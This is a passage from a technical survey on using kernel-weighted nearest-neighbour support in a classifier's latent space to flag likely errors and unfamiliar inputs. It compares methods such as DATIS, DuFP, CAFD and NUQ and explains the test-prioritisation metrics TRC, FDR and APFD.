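The logarithm is infinite when none of the K neighbours has the true label. Replacing p with 0.99p + 0.01/C, where C is the number of classes, keeps the loss finite. An example with no neighbour of its own class then adds the same amount to the loss at every τ, so it does not affect the choice of τ.

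Karpusha and colleagues compare fitting τ to temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one fitted number. Unlike temperature scaling, fitting τ can change the predicted class, because NED adds up several weights for each class. In the worked example, the prediction changes from "cat" at τ = 0.5 to "dog" at τ = 5.

Minimising the loss above makes the neighbours good at predicting labels. If the neighbours are used only to check the network's predictions, a more direct loss treats the support for the predicted class as the probability that the network is right. This loss is −log(support) when the prediction is correct and −log(1 − support) when it is wrong, with the same protection against infinite values. A team that only needs a ranking can choose the τ that puts the most held-out errors near the top.

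The NED paper is inconsistent about which examples to fit T on. Its abstract and introduction describe using held-out validation data, but its description of the method has T fitted on the support set (the paper's name for the reference set) "instead of" held-out data. The choice may make little difference in the paper's experiments, since the network had not trained on the reference examples, but it makes a large difference for an ordinary classifier, whose reference set is its training set.

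### Two ways training examples leak

The first leak, already mentioned, occurs when a training example counts as its own neighbour. Suppose the photograph in the worked example is in the reference set and replaces the fifth neighbour. If its true label is "cat", the support for the network's prediction of "cat" rises from 0.61 to 0.78. If its true label is "dog", the support falls to 0.36. The score now depends on the photograph's own true label, which determines whether the prediction is correct. A model trained on such scores to predict failures would give them far too much weight, because new inputs have no stored copy with the true label.

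The same leak prevents a useful fit of τ. As τ approaches 0, each example's weight on itself approaches 1, so the support for its own label also approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. Minimising the loss would therefore select the smallest candidate τ, regardless of the data.

Leave-one-out scoring fixes this by removing each example from its own list of neighbours, as *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* does. The simplest way is to search for K + 1 neighbours and drop the one with the example's own index. Dropping everything at distance 0 would also remove duplicates. It is safest to remove all the copies together, because a second copy of the photograph with the same label brings back the leak.

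The second leak remains after leave-one-out, because the network clusters training examples more tightly than new inputs. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the training examples of each class shrink almost to a single point. A training example may therefore have 50 close neighbours of its own class, while a new input of the same class has neighbours that are farther away and have more mixed labels. A τ fitted on training examples tends to be too small for new inputs, and their support scores tend to be too extreme.

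*Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* allows its error-predicting model to learn from the training set as long as the classifier still makes some mistakes there to learn from. Those mistakes may not resemble the ones it makes on new inputs. The same concern applies to CAFD's failure predictor. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured CAFD's performance on separate test images, so the second leak would make the predictor worse but would not inflate its results.

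Only examples set aside before the network is trained avoid both leaks. Removing examples from the reference set after training prevents them from being their own neighbours, but the network has still fitted them. Li and colleagues reserved 10% of the training data to tune DuFP, but they used networks that other people had already trained, presumably on data that included that 10%.

If there are enough held-out examples, they can also serve as the reference set, with leave-one-out scoring to fit τ. Their latent vectors should have the same distribution as those of new inputs, as the derivation of NED assumes. The drawback is that each class has fewer potential neighbours, only about 50 if there are 5,000 held-out examples of 100 classes.

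### Small and large classes

Weights that fall steeply with distance let a class with far fewer than K examples get high support, as in Stanford Online Products. But when classes differ in size, a τ fitted to the average loss mostly reflects the large ones. Computing the loss separately for each class shows whether that τ works poorly for the small ones. Averaging these class losses, instead of the losses of individual examples, gives every class equal influence on the choice of τ.

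DuFP sets the neighbourhood size as a fraction of each class, equal to 0.3 divided by the square root of the training set size. For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 examples per class, this gives about 7 neighbours per class. When Li and colleagues varied the 0.3 from 0.1 to 3, DuFP's performance changed by less than 2%.

DuFP ranks inputs partly by how strongly the nearest rival class competes with the predicted one. The logarithm of that ratio has two parts:

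d · log(r_predicted / r_rival) + log(n_rival / n_predicted)

Here r is the distance needed to reach the set proportion of a class, n is the number of training examples in the class and d is the number of dimensions in the latent vector. The second part corrects for class size. Li and colleagues argue from this formula that DuFP should cope with very unequal classes, though they expect noisier estimates for the rarest ones. They did not test it on data with very unequal classes. The correction is weak in a 512-dimensional latent space. A rival class 100 times as large adds log 100, or 4.6, while a 1% difference between the two distances changes the first part by 5.1.

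### Shrinking the reference set

A smaller reference set saves memory and search time. Mandelbaum and Weinshall reduced theirs to 5% of its original size, about 25 images per class in CIFAR-100, without losing performance. One of the two methods they used, Condensed Nearest Neighbours, goes through the training set and keeps an example only if the examples kept so far would misclassify it. It therefore tends to keep examples near the boundaries between classes.

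*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) describes another method, which removes one of any two training examples that have the same predicted class and are less than a small distance ε apart. An input's distance to its nearest remaining example can then grow by at most ε. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the training set's size, but the procedure runs only once. The user has to choose ε and cannot directly specify how many examples should remain.

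Both methods suit a nearest-distance measure better than a support score. If 100 nearly identical cat examples are reduced to one, the distance to that part of the latent space barely changes, but the cats lose almost all their votes. A random sample keeps the proportions roughly right, so it is safer when the support is meant to be a probability. Taking equal numbers from every class protects small classes but changes the class shares, so the weights need the correction for class frequency described earlier.

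If the neighbours are drawn from a random sample of the training set, K should shrink in proportion to the sample. Fifty neighbours among 50,000 examples cover about the same region as five among 5,000. If K stays the same, the distances to the neighbours change, so τ has to be refitted.

### Running time and search

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues timed several methods on one server with an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card. The times are for scoring an entire test set:

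| Test set | Network | DeepGini | CAFD | DATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 images | ResNet-18 | 3.5 s | 8.4 s | 8.5 s |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | ResNet-152 | 29 s | 36 s | 137 s |
| ImageNet, 50,000 images | ResNet-101 | 105 s | 840 s | 1,321 s |

DATIS took 22 minutes on ImageNet, or 26 milliseconds per image, compared with 2 milliseconds for DeepGini. The support score can be computed faster than that. CAFD computes it along with its other features, and took 735 seconds longer than DeepGini, or about 15 milliseconds more per image. On CIFAR-100, CAFD took 7 seconds longer than DeepGini. DATIS computes the support for every class, which may account for some of its extra time.

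These times appear to leave out preparing the reference set. At the speed DeepGini's figure implies, just running ImageNet's 1.28 million training images through the network would take about 45 minutes. The preparation is needed only once for each trained network, but it has to be repeated after retraining because the latent space changes.

Published comparisons also differ in which steps they time. Li and colleagues report 14.6 seconds for DATIS on CIFAR-10, without its step for removing redundant images, and 0.03 seconds for DeepGini. By these times, DATIS is almost 500 times as slow as DeepGini, rather than 2.4 times as in the table, evidently because the 0.03 seconds covers only the arithmetic on probabilities that the network has already produced. Their longest time for DATIS was about 25 minutes, for 70,000 test texts and 560,000 training texts.

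An exact search compares each input with every stored vector, so the amount of computation grows with both the number of vectors and their length. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and ResNet-101's vectors of 2,048 numbers, that is about 2.6 billion multiplications per input. Graphics cards do these calculations well. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which looks for unfamiliar objects in road scenes, ran exact searches on a graphics card with Faiss, a widely used library for similarity search. The requirements listed for the *DATIS* code include scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, but no library dedicated to approximate search.

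Intel's oneAPI Data Analytics Library offers a k-d tree, which finds the exact nearest neighbours. It divides the space into regions and skips those that cannot contain a closer neighbour than the ones already found. With hundreds of dimensions, however, it can seldom skip many regions, so comparing the input with every training example on a graphics card is often faster.

Approximate search is the alternative for very large reference sets. Mandelbaum and Weinshall cite a method that finds 99% of the true neighbours 10 to 100 times as fast as an exact search. With a million stored vectors of 1,000 entries, comparing an input with all of them takes about a billion operations. Cutting the reference set to 5% reduces this to 50 million, and they estimate that adding a tenfold faster search reduces it to at most 5 million.

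The 1% of neighbours that the approximate search misses can matter if one of them is very close. Without its nearest cat, the worked example's support for "cat" would fall from 0.61 to 0.23. The risk is greatest when τ is small and a few neighbours have most of the weight. A sensible check is to run the exact and approximate searches on about a thousand inputs and compare the support scores, since the percentage of neighbours found doesn't show how much weight the missing ones had.

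Memory is usually easier to manage. *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* kept 1.2 million ImageNet vectors of 1,536 entries each in 5 gigabytes, small enough for a modern workstation. Storing each entry in two bytes instead of four cuts the space in half. The rounding can change the order of neighbours at nearly equal distances, but this has little effect on the support unless τ is very small.

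## What low support reveals and what it misses

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who use the score in CAFD, say low support can occur because the neighbouring training examples have conflicting labels or because the input is relatively isolated. The formula guarantees only the link with labels, so an input far from all the training data can have any support from 0 to 1.

Support is the share of the neighbours' weight that falls on those with the predicted label, so a support of 0.2 means that 80% of the weight falls on other classes. When support is low, the neighbours usually have a mix of labels, but not always. If the network predicts "cat" and every neighbour is a dog, the support is 0 even though the neighbours all have the same label.

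Support does not show how far away the neighbours are overall, because dividing by the total weight cancels any amount added equally to their squared distances. In the worked example, the support for "cat" was 0.61. Adding 10 to all five squared distances multiplies each weight by exp(−20), or about 2 billionths. The support is still 0.61, but the total weight falls from about 1.38 to about 3 billionths.

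Such a shift can easily happen in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions. If an input moves a distance h at right angles to the lines joining it to its five neighbours, Pythagoras' theorem adds h² to every squared distance. ResNet-18's latent space has 512 dimensions, so at least 507 independent directions are at right angles to all five lines. Moving about 3.2 units in any of them adds 10 to each squared distance, and the support stays the same unless other examples become nearer.

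### How distance can push support to 0 or 1

An input can also move in a direction along which its neighbours differ. Suppose its latent vector is Ru, where u is a direction of length 1 and R is the distance from the origin. As in the earlier expansion of the squared distance, the input's own squared length cancels when the weights of training examples i and j are compared:

wᵢ / wⱼ = exp([2R u·(zᵢ − zⱼ) − ‖zᵢ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²] / τ)

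As R grows, the first term grows while the other two stay fixed. If example i lies even slightly farther along u than example j, the ratio of i's weight to j's therefore grows without bound. In the limit, the example farthest along u has all the weight, so the support tends to 1 if that example has the predicted label and to 0 otherwise.

For example, take a cat at (0.8, 0.6), a dog at (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 0.5. The network predicts "cat" for an input that moves outwards along the first axis:

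| R | Support for "cat" | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |

The softmax confidence also approaches 1 as the latent vector grows longer. Distance alone can therefore bring both scores close to 1, so their agreement adds no evidence that the prediction is right.

Experiments with noise show that an input's nearest training examples often share a label even when they are far from it. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, tested small networks on ordinary inputs and on inputs that random noise had made largely meaningless. They checked whether all K nearest training examples had the predicted label in every layer they examined, which implies a support of 1 at any bandwidth. On electricity-grid stability data, all the neighbours had the predicted label for 69% of the ordinary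 inputs and 78% of the noisy ones. Only 46% of the predictions for those noisy inputs with unanimous neighbours were correct. On measurements of iris flowers, the share fell only from 91% for ordinary inputs to 82% for noisy ones. These datasets are much simpler than photographs, so the exact figures may not carry over to image classifiers.

### When isolated inputs do score low

An isolated input has low support either when a single neighbour has nearly all the weight and its label differs from the prediction, or when the distant neighbours have mixed labels and similar weights. For example, if five neighbours, each from a different class, all lie at squared distances between 10.0 and 10.1, and τ = 0.5, no class can have support above 0.24.

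Unfamiliar inputs may often have neighbours from several classes because their latent vectors tend to be shorter than those of familiar inputs, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports for images. If an input is very close to the origin, its squared distance to training example i is about ‖zᵢ‖², the squared length of that example's vector. Its nearest neighbours are then the training examples with the shortest vectors, which may belong to several classes.

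Length-normalisation fixes R at 1, so the far-away limit cannot occur. An input is then isolated if it points in a different direction from every training example. Suppose its cosines with its nearest neighbours are between 0.28 and 0.30, which gives squared distances between 1.40 and 1.44. With τ = 0.1, the largest weight is only about 1.5 times the smallest, so the support is close to an unweighted vote. The support is low if the neighbours have many different labels, but it is still 1 if they all have the predicted label.

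*Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* measured label agreement and distance separately on ImageNet. Agreement was the share of the 200 nearest training examples whose label matched the prediction, which is the support score without distance weights. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random pair correctly. In the test for unfamiliar images, each pair contains an unfamiliar image and a correctly classified familiar one. In the test for ordinary errors, each pair contains a wrong prediction and a correct one.

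| Inputs to detect | Label agreement | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Images from classes outside the training set | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.943 | 0.952 |
| Ordinary errors on ImageNet | 0.818 | 0.772 |

The claim about isolation is therefore partly right, since unfamiliar images often do have neighbours with mixed labels. But the test's setup made this result more likely. The network had 1,000 classes to mix, and 200 equal votes show a mixture that steep weights might hide by giving one neighbour nearly all the weight. On ordinary errors, distance did clearly worse than agreement. The paper's explanation is that many misclassified images lie close to training data that the network cannot tell apart, rather than in unusual parts of the latent space.

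### Unanimous neighbours and a wrong prediction

Support and distance don't reveal an error when the input lies close to many training examples of the wrong class. Suppose a photograph shows a white dog, but its latent vector falls in the middle of the cat cluster. The final layer predicts "cat", and the 50 nearest training examples are all cats, so the support is 1 and the total weight is high.

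The prediction and the neighbours are wrong together because both depend on the photograph only through its latent vector z. If a dog and a cat have exactly the same z, any score computed from z alone is the same for both, including softmax confidence, support, total weight and distance to each training example.

Kotelevskii and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, the class with the most kernel-weighted support matched the network's prediction for 97.5% of test images. If such a network were wrong about 20% of the time, the wrong class it predicted would also have the most support in at least seven-eighths of its errors. Some of these errors might still have support of only 0.4 or 0.5, so ranking predictions from lowest to highest support could place them ahead of safer predictions. The disagreements occurred mostly on images whose class shares were already very mixed, on average at about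 the 95th percentile of the test set for how mixed they were.

A network can also map an unfamiliar input to the same place in the latent space as familiar ones, and then even a perfect measure of distance would miss it. To reduce this risk, Kotelevskii and colleagues trained their image networks with spectral normalisation, a constraint on each layer's weights that is meant to keep different inputs apart in the latent space. Spectral normalisation has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help a team that receives an already trained network.

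More evidence has to come from outside z. One source is a second network, which improved the neighbour score in Mandelbaum and Weinshall's experiments. Another is earlier versions of the same network, saved during training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, use 30 saved versions in all and compare the final network's probabilities with those of each other version. They add up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities and halve the result. If an earlier version gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the final network gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the difference is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

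On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, the average difference was substantially larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Each copy of the network has its own latent space, so an image that lies among examples of the wrong class in the final network may not have done so in an earlier copy. However, the method needs copies saved during training, and it cannot detect an error that all of them make with similar confidence.

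### Neural collapse

Long training can tie support even more closely to the softmax output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets and continued long after the networks had fitted nearly all the training examples. They observed four related changes, which they named neural collapse:

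- The latent vectors of each class converged on their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With ten classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/9.
- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's prediction approached a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

If the collapse were complete, all 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class would share a single latent vector. With a typical K, such as 50, every neighbour would come from the class with the nearest mean, which is also the class the network predicts. Support would then be 1 for every input, so it could not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

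Using the entire training set as neighbours would avoid this but would only reproduce the softmax output. Let m_c be the mean of class c, with both z and m_c measured from the overall mean, and suppose that the classes are equally large. Since the means have equal lengths, expanding the squared distances and cancelling the shared terms gives

support for c = exp(2 z·m_c / τ) / Σₖ exp(2 z·mₖ / τ)

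The network's logit for class c is κ z·m_c plus a constant shared by all classes, where κ is a positive scaling factor. The support is therefore the softmax of the logits multiplied by 2/(κτ), which is temperature scaling. If τ = 2/κ, the support for the predicted class equals the softmax confidence.

Collapse also makes the support tend to 1, not 0, as an input moves far away in a direction u. Its nearest neighbours are then the training examples farthest along u, which belong to the class whose mean is farthest along u. The network predicts that class too, because the final layer's weights line up with the class means.

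Real networks only approach this state. Papyan and colleagues encouraged it by training for hundreds of passes through the data and leaving out random changes to the images, which are commonly used to limit overfitting. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, lists training past zero error and noise-free labels among the requirements. New inputs also scatter more widely around the class means than training examples do. Any information that support adds to softmax confidence must come from the remaining variation within classes or from differences between the real clusters and this symmetrical arrangement.

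A histogram of support scores on held-out inputs shows how much the scores vary. If nearly all the inputs score above 0.99, including the misclassified ones, the score is of little use for finding errors. A larger K or an earlier layer may help.

### Measuring isolation separately

The simplest measure of isolation is the logarithm of the total weight, which is already calculated when computing support. In the worked example, adding 10 to every squared distance lowers this logarithm from 0.32 to −19.7. Because the values depend on τ and on the scale of the latent space, they are meaningful only when compared with those for held-out inputs. When τ is small, the total weight depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest neighbour, so one stray or duplicated training example can make an isolated input look well supported.

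The distance to the Kth nearest neighbour does not depend on τ, and it is small only if K training examples are close. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* treats an input as unfamiliar when this distance exceeds a threshold. The paper chooses the threshold using only familiar inputs, so that most of them, typically 95%, fall below it.

The latent vectors should be normalised first, because short vectors can make an unfamiliar input look close. If a familiar input and its neighbour both have length 10 and their cosine is 0.95, their squared distance is 100 + 100 − 190 = 10. If an unfamiliar input has length 2, its neighbour has length 4 and their cosine is 0.7, their squared distance is 4 + 16 − 11.2 = 8.8. The unfamiliar input is closer to its neighbour, although their directions match less well. After normalisation, the squared distances are 0.1 for the familiar input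 and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one.

With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the distance check wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while softmax confidence accepted 58%. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the averages were 55% for distance and 67% for softmax confidence. Nearly all of this advantage came from pictures of textures, one of the four test collections, where distance accepted 11% and softmax confidence 68%. Distance did slightly worse than softmax confidence on pictures of plants and animals and on one of the two collections of scenes. A distance check may therefore work very well for some kinds of unfamiliar input and badly for others.

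Training the ImageNet network to pull images of the same class together lowered the average for distance to 38%. Distance can also use a much smaller reference set than support. The results hardly changed with a random 1% of ImageNet's training images and K = 10 instead of 1,000.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the reference set's own Kth-neighbour distances. With 50,000 reference examples and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 47,500th smallest distance. If the reference set is the classifier's training set, this threshold is likely to be too low, because training examples cluster more tightly than new inputs. More than 5% of familiar inputs would then count as isolated. Setting the threshold from the distances between held-out inputs and the training set avoids this problem.

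Virani and colleagues instead look for training examples within a fixed radius. A search for the K nearest examples always finds K of them, but a fixed radius may contain none. Their method gives one of three verdicts:

- "I know" if every example within the radius has the predicted label.
- "I may know" if the predicted label is present along with others.
- "I don't know" if the predicted label is absent.

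On the noisy electricity-grid inputs, the K nearest neighbours all had the predicted label for 78% of predictions. With a fixed radius, only 0.1% of predictions received the verdict "I know". On ordinary inputs, 62% still received it, compared with 69% when using the K nearest neighbours.

The verdict "I don't know" covers both an empty neighbourhood and one full of examples from another class. These cases call for different responses, so recording how many examples the search found is useful. The radius is also hard to choose. Every verdict becomes "I don't know" as the radius shrinks towards zero, and "I may know" when it is large enough to include all the training data. Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" verdicts on held-out data. A single radius may still be too strict where training examples are sparse and too loose where they are dense.

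### Combining conflict and isolation in one score

Kotelevskii and colleagues' method, NUQ, adds two terms. The first is 1 minus the highest class support, which measures conflict. The second estimates how unreliable the class shares are where training data are scarce:

isolation term = 2√(2/π) · √(a·v / (N·p(z)))

Here N is the number of training examples, p(z) is the estimated density of training data around the input, and a is a constant that depends on the kernel. The factor v is the largest value of P(1 − P) over the classes, where P is a class's support.

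In the worked example, v is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.24. Adding 10 to every squared distance divides the kernel estimate of p(z) by exp(20), which multiplies the isolation term by exp(10), or about 22,000. NUQ therefore gives different scores to two inputs that have the same support. But if all K neighbours have the same label, P is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, so v and the isolation term are both 0, however far away the neighbours are. One remedy is to replace P with 0.99P + 0.01/C, as in the fitting of τ, so that v never reaches 0. Another is to use the density on its own.

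NUQ's isolation term nevertheless detected unfamiliar images well. For a network trained on ImageNet, it correctly ranked 99.5% and 82.4% of familiar–unfamiliar pairs on two test collections, compared with 80.4% and 28.2% for softmax confidence. One collection has images from classes outside the usual ImageNet set and the other has artistic renditions of familiar classes, but the paper's table and discussion are inconsistent about which result belongs to which collection. With 1,000 classes, unanimous neighbours may have been too rare to matter much. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, NUQ scored 89.7% on house numbers. DDU, which uses density alone, scored 89.6%, so NUQ's result there probably came mostly from its density estimate.

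DuFP avoids the problem of unanimous neighbours by keeping its two measures separate until the last step. Its starting point is the density of each class around the input, which Li and colleagues estimate from r_c, the distance needed to reach a set fraction η of the class:

f(z | c) = η / (V · r_cᵈ)

Here d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If P is the class probability that Bayes' rule gives, ĉ is the predicted class and c* is the most probable other class, the two measures are

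ambiguity = P(c* | z) / P(ĉ | z)

atypicality = 1 / f(z | ĉ)

For example, suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, d = 512, and the distances needed are 0.5 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. If both distances double, their ratio and the ambiguity stay the same, but the logarithm of the atypicality rises by 512 × log 2, or about 355. Much like support, ambiguity therefore doesn't measure how isolated an input is, but atypicality does. Atypicality is of little help when an input lies well inside two overlapping classes. Li and colleagues illustrate both limitations with two interlocking crescents of points. Points far outside both crescents appear safe when judged by ambiguity, and atypicality underestimates the risk at the boundary between the crescents.

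DuFP takes the logarithm of each measure, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and combines the results:

risk = (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality

Li and colleagues varied λ from 0, which uses ambiguity alone, to 1, which uses atypicality alone, and measured how early the ranking placed misclassified inputs. As λ increased, performance rose and then fell, so a mixture generally beat either measure alone. They used held-out data to choose a default of λ = 0.2, but chose only 0.01 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They attribute the lower value to a latent space with many dimensions, many classes and few examples per class.

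Atypicality's influence depends on the rescaling as well as on these values, so they don't mean that it provides 20% or 1% of the useful information. If most inputs have log atypicalities between 0 and 100 and one has 1,000, the rescaling squeezes the rest into the range from 0 to 0.1, and atypicality hardly affects their order. Capping extreme values before rescaling would prevent this. A test set with many unfamiliar inputs would probably also need a larger λ than one drawn from the same source as the training data.

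### Reading support and distance together

It helps to keep support and distance as two numbers because the right response depends on both. A reasonable starting point is to call neighbours "far" when the distance to the Kth neighbour exceeds the 95th percentile for held-out inputs. The cut-off for support can be based on the error rates of held-out inputs at different levels of support, or on how many inputs people can label.

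| Support | Neighbours | Likely situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near | The input resembles training examples of the predicted class. | Accept the prediction if the softmax confidence is also high. Label a small random sample to find errors that the network and the neighbours share. |
| Low | Near | Classes overlap, or the neighbours favour a different class from the network. | Label these inputs early. Inspect the nearest examples, whose most common label is a good alternative to the prediction. |
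| High | Far | The network is extrapolating, and the distant neighbours happen to have the predicted label. | Disregard the support, even if the softmax confidence is high. Have a person check the input. |
| Low | Far | The input is unfamiliar, and the training data offer little guidance. | Have a person label the input without suggesting the neighbours' classes. Check whether it belongs to a class the network does not know, and collect more examples if similar inputs keep appearing. |

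## Using support to choose which test inputs to label

If a network misclassifies 5% of its test images, a team that labels 100 test images at random will find about five errors. Ranking the whole test set by risk and labelling the top 100 should find many more. Low support is a natural sign of risk here because the only labels needed to compute it are the training labels the team already has.

Published comparisons differ on whether methods that use support, such as DATIS and CAFD, beat simple scores such as DeepGini, partly because the comparisons use different measures of success.

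### Three measures of success

Test-relative coverage (TRC) compares the number of errors found with the most that anyone could have found:

TRC = misclassifications in the selection / min(budget, misclassifications in the whole test set)

If a test set has 20 misclassified inputs and the budget is 10, a selection that contains 8 of them scores 8/10 = 0.8. With a budget of 40, a selection that contains 15 of them scores 15/20 = 0.75.

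The fault detection rate (FDR) has the same form but counts distinct faults, meaning estimated root causes:

FDR = distinct faults in the selection / min(budget, distinct faults in the whole test set)

In their CAFD experiments, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues estimated that a ResNet-18 had 319 faults on CIFAR-10. A selection of 100 images that reveals 75 of them has an FDR of 75/100 = 0.75. A selection of 500 images that reveals 233 has a lower FDR, 233/319 = 0.73, even though it reveals about three times as many faults. FDR therefore can't be compared across budgets, and neither can TRC.

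APFD, short for "average percentage of fault detection", judges the ranking of the whole test set. Despite the name, the papers discussed here use it to count misclassifications. If M of the N inputs are misclassified, then

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the misclassified inputs) / (N·M) + 1/(2N)

With ten inputs and errors at positions 1 and 4, the score is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. The best possible order puts the errors at positions 1 and 2 and scores 0.90, while a random order averages 0.50.

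APFD can be calculated from the error rate e and the measure used in earlier sections, the chance A that a random misclassified input ranks ahead of a random correct one. The formula is APFD = e/2 + (1 − e)·A. In the example, 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so APFD is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.80. Because A is at most 1, APFD can never exceed 1 − e/2, so a network that gets half its inputs wrong cannot score above 0.75, however good the ranking.

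APFD depends on the position of every error in the ranking, but a small labelling budget covers only the top. Moving one error from position 9,000 to position 5,000 raises APFD as much as moving 40 errors up by 100 places each, but it makes no difference to someone who can label only 100 inputs.

APFD also doesn't work for comparing small selections, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out in MetaSel. Suppose one selection of ten inputs has a single error, in first place, and another has five errors, in the first five places. APFD calculated within each selection is 0.95 for the first and 0.75 for the second, even though the second contains five times as many errors.

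### Counting errors or counting faults

Many misclassified images can have the same cause. Suppose two methods each select 100 images from a large test set that contains well over 100 misclassified images and well over 100 faults. The first method finds 80 misclassified images, mostly cats in dim light, that belong to 20 faults. The second finds 60 that belong to 50 faults. The first scores higher on TRC (0.80 against 0.60), and the second scores higher on FDR (0.50 against 0.20). TRC suits a team that wants to correct as many wrong predictions as possible, while FDR suits one that wants to learn what kinds of mistake the network makes.

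The choice of measure also affects how real methods compare. In DuFP's benchmark, margin and DeepGini both have an APFD of about 77.2 out of 100 on clean CIFAR-10 images. In CAFD's experiments, the 500 ImageNet images that DeepGini ranked riskiest had an FDR of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for margin's top 500. APFD covers the whole ranking rather than the top 1%, but the networks also differ, so the choice of measure may not explain the entire gap.

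Counting faults requires deciding which errors belong together. For CAFD, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran the misclassified images through VGG-16, a separate image network, compressed the resulting features and grouped nearby images with a clustering algorithm. Each cluster counts as one fault, which is counted as detected if the selection includes any image from that cluster.

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such clusters correspond to real causes. They retrained a network on 85% of one cluster and measured the gain in accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. The average gains were 67 and 21 percentage points for handwritten digits, and 79 and 16 for film reviews. Members of a cluster therefore seem to share a cause, but the causes overlap, since retraining on one cluster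 also improves accuracy on the others.

The clusters also depend on the features. On the film reviews, a standard measure of cluster separation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.91 with features from one language model and 0.16 with features from another. A figure such as 319 faults is an estimate, useful mainly for comparing methods under the same clustering.

### How DATIS scores an input

Li and colleagues designed DATIS to select inputs in two steps. (DuFP, by a different Li and colleagues, is a separate method.) The first step computes the support for every class and scores each input by a ratio:

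DATIS score = highest support among the other classes / support for the predicted class

In the worked example, "cat" has a support of 0.61 and "dog" has 0.39, so a prediction of "cat" scores 0.65. If the network had predicted "dog", the score would be 1.53. A score above 1 means that another class has more support than the one the network predicted.

The ratio can order inputs differently from 1 minus support:

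| Input | Support for the predicted class | Support for other classes | 1 − support | DATIS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | six classes at 0.10 each | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.45 | one class at 0.50, another at 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.11 |

Ranking by 1 minus support puts A first, while DATIS puts B first. If support were a calibrated probability, the prediction for A would have a 60% chance of being wrong and the prediction for B a 55% chance, so 1 minus support would give the right order. But support is often poorly calibrated, and in B another class has more support than the predicted one. Both scores use the same neighbours, so a team can compute both and see which finds more errors on held-out data. With two classes, or whenever a single rival class has all the remaining weight, both scores give the same order.

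DATIS resembles margin, which compares the two highest softmax probabilities. The network always predicts the class with the highest softmax probability, so the most extreme margin score is a tie. The predicted class need not have the highest support, however, so the DATIS score can go well past 1, and the inputs it ranks riskiest are those where another class has more support than the predicted one, rather than near-ties. This may be why DATIS does not share margin's tendency to select many images with the same fault. On CIFAR-100, the 100 images that DATIS ranked riskiest revealed 20 more faults than margin's top 100.

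### When a class has no support

If none of the K neighbours has the predicted label, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Every such input would tie for first place, and a small budget might not cover them all. The formula given by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues has no rule for this case.

One remedy is to add a small constant to the numerator and denominator of the ratio. With a constant of 0.01, an input whose neighbours are all dogs scores 1.01/0.01 = 101, and one whose neighbours are evenly spread over ten other classes scores 0.11/0.01 = 11. Inputs whose neighbours clearly favour one other class then come first. Another remedy is to find the nearest training example with the predicted label, however far away it is, and use its weight in the denominator. This takes an extra search, but only for inputs with no neighbours that have the predicted label.

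A small τ can also make the denominator tiny but not zero. For example, if the closest rival is at a squared distance of 1, the closest example of the predicted class is at 6, and τ = 0.1, the ratio is about exp(50). Ranking by the logarithm of the ratio gives the same order and avoids these large numbers.

Ties at the other end are more common. The score is 0 if all K neighbours have the predicted label, which can be true of most inputs to an accurate network. DATIS cannot order these inputs, whereas margin still separates a prediction at 0.99 from one at 0.80. Breaking ties by softmax confidence is an easy improvement.

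These ties can lower APFD considerably without affecting the top of the ranking. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 500 errors. DATIS places 400 of them among the first 1,300 inputs, at an average position of 650. The other 100 are scattered at random among the 8,700 inputs that score 0, at an average position of about 5,650. The APFD is 0.84. A method that ordered the first 400 errors equally well but placed the other 100 at an average position of 3,000 would have an APFD of 0.89. With a budget of 1,000 labels, both methods would find the same number of errors.

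### Removing near-duplicates

DATIS's second step uses the distances between selected inputs to remove any that probably reveal the same fault as another. A simple version goes down the ranking and skips any input within a set distance of one already chosen, until the budget is used up. It would keep only one of five nearly identical misclassified photographs. This tends to raise the number of distinct faults found, but it can lower TRC, because the replacements rank lower and are less likely to be errors.

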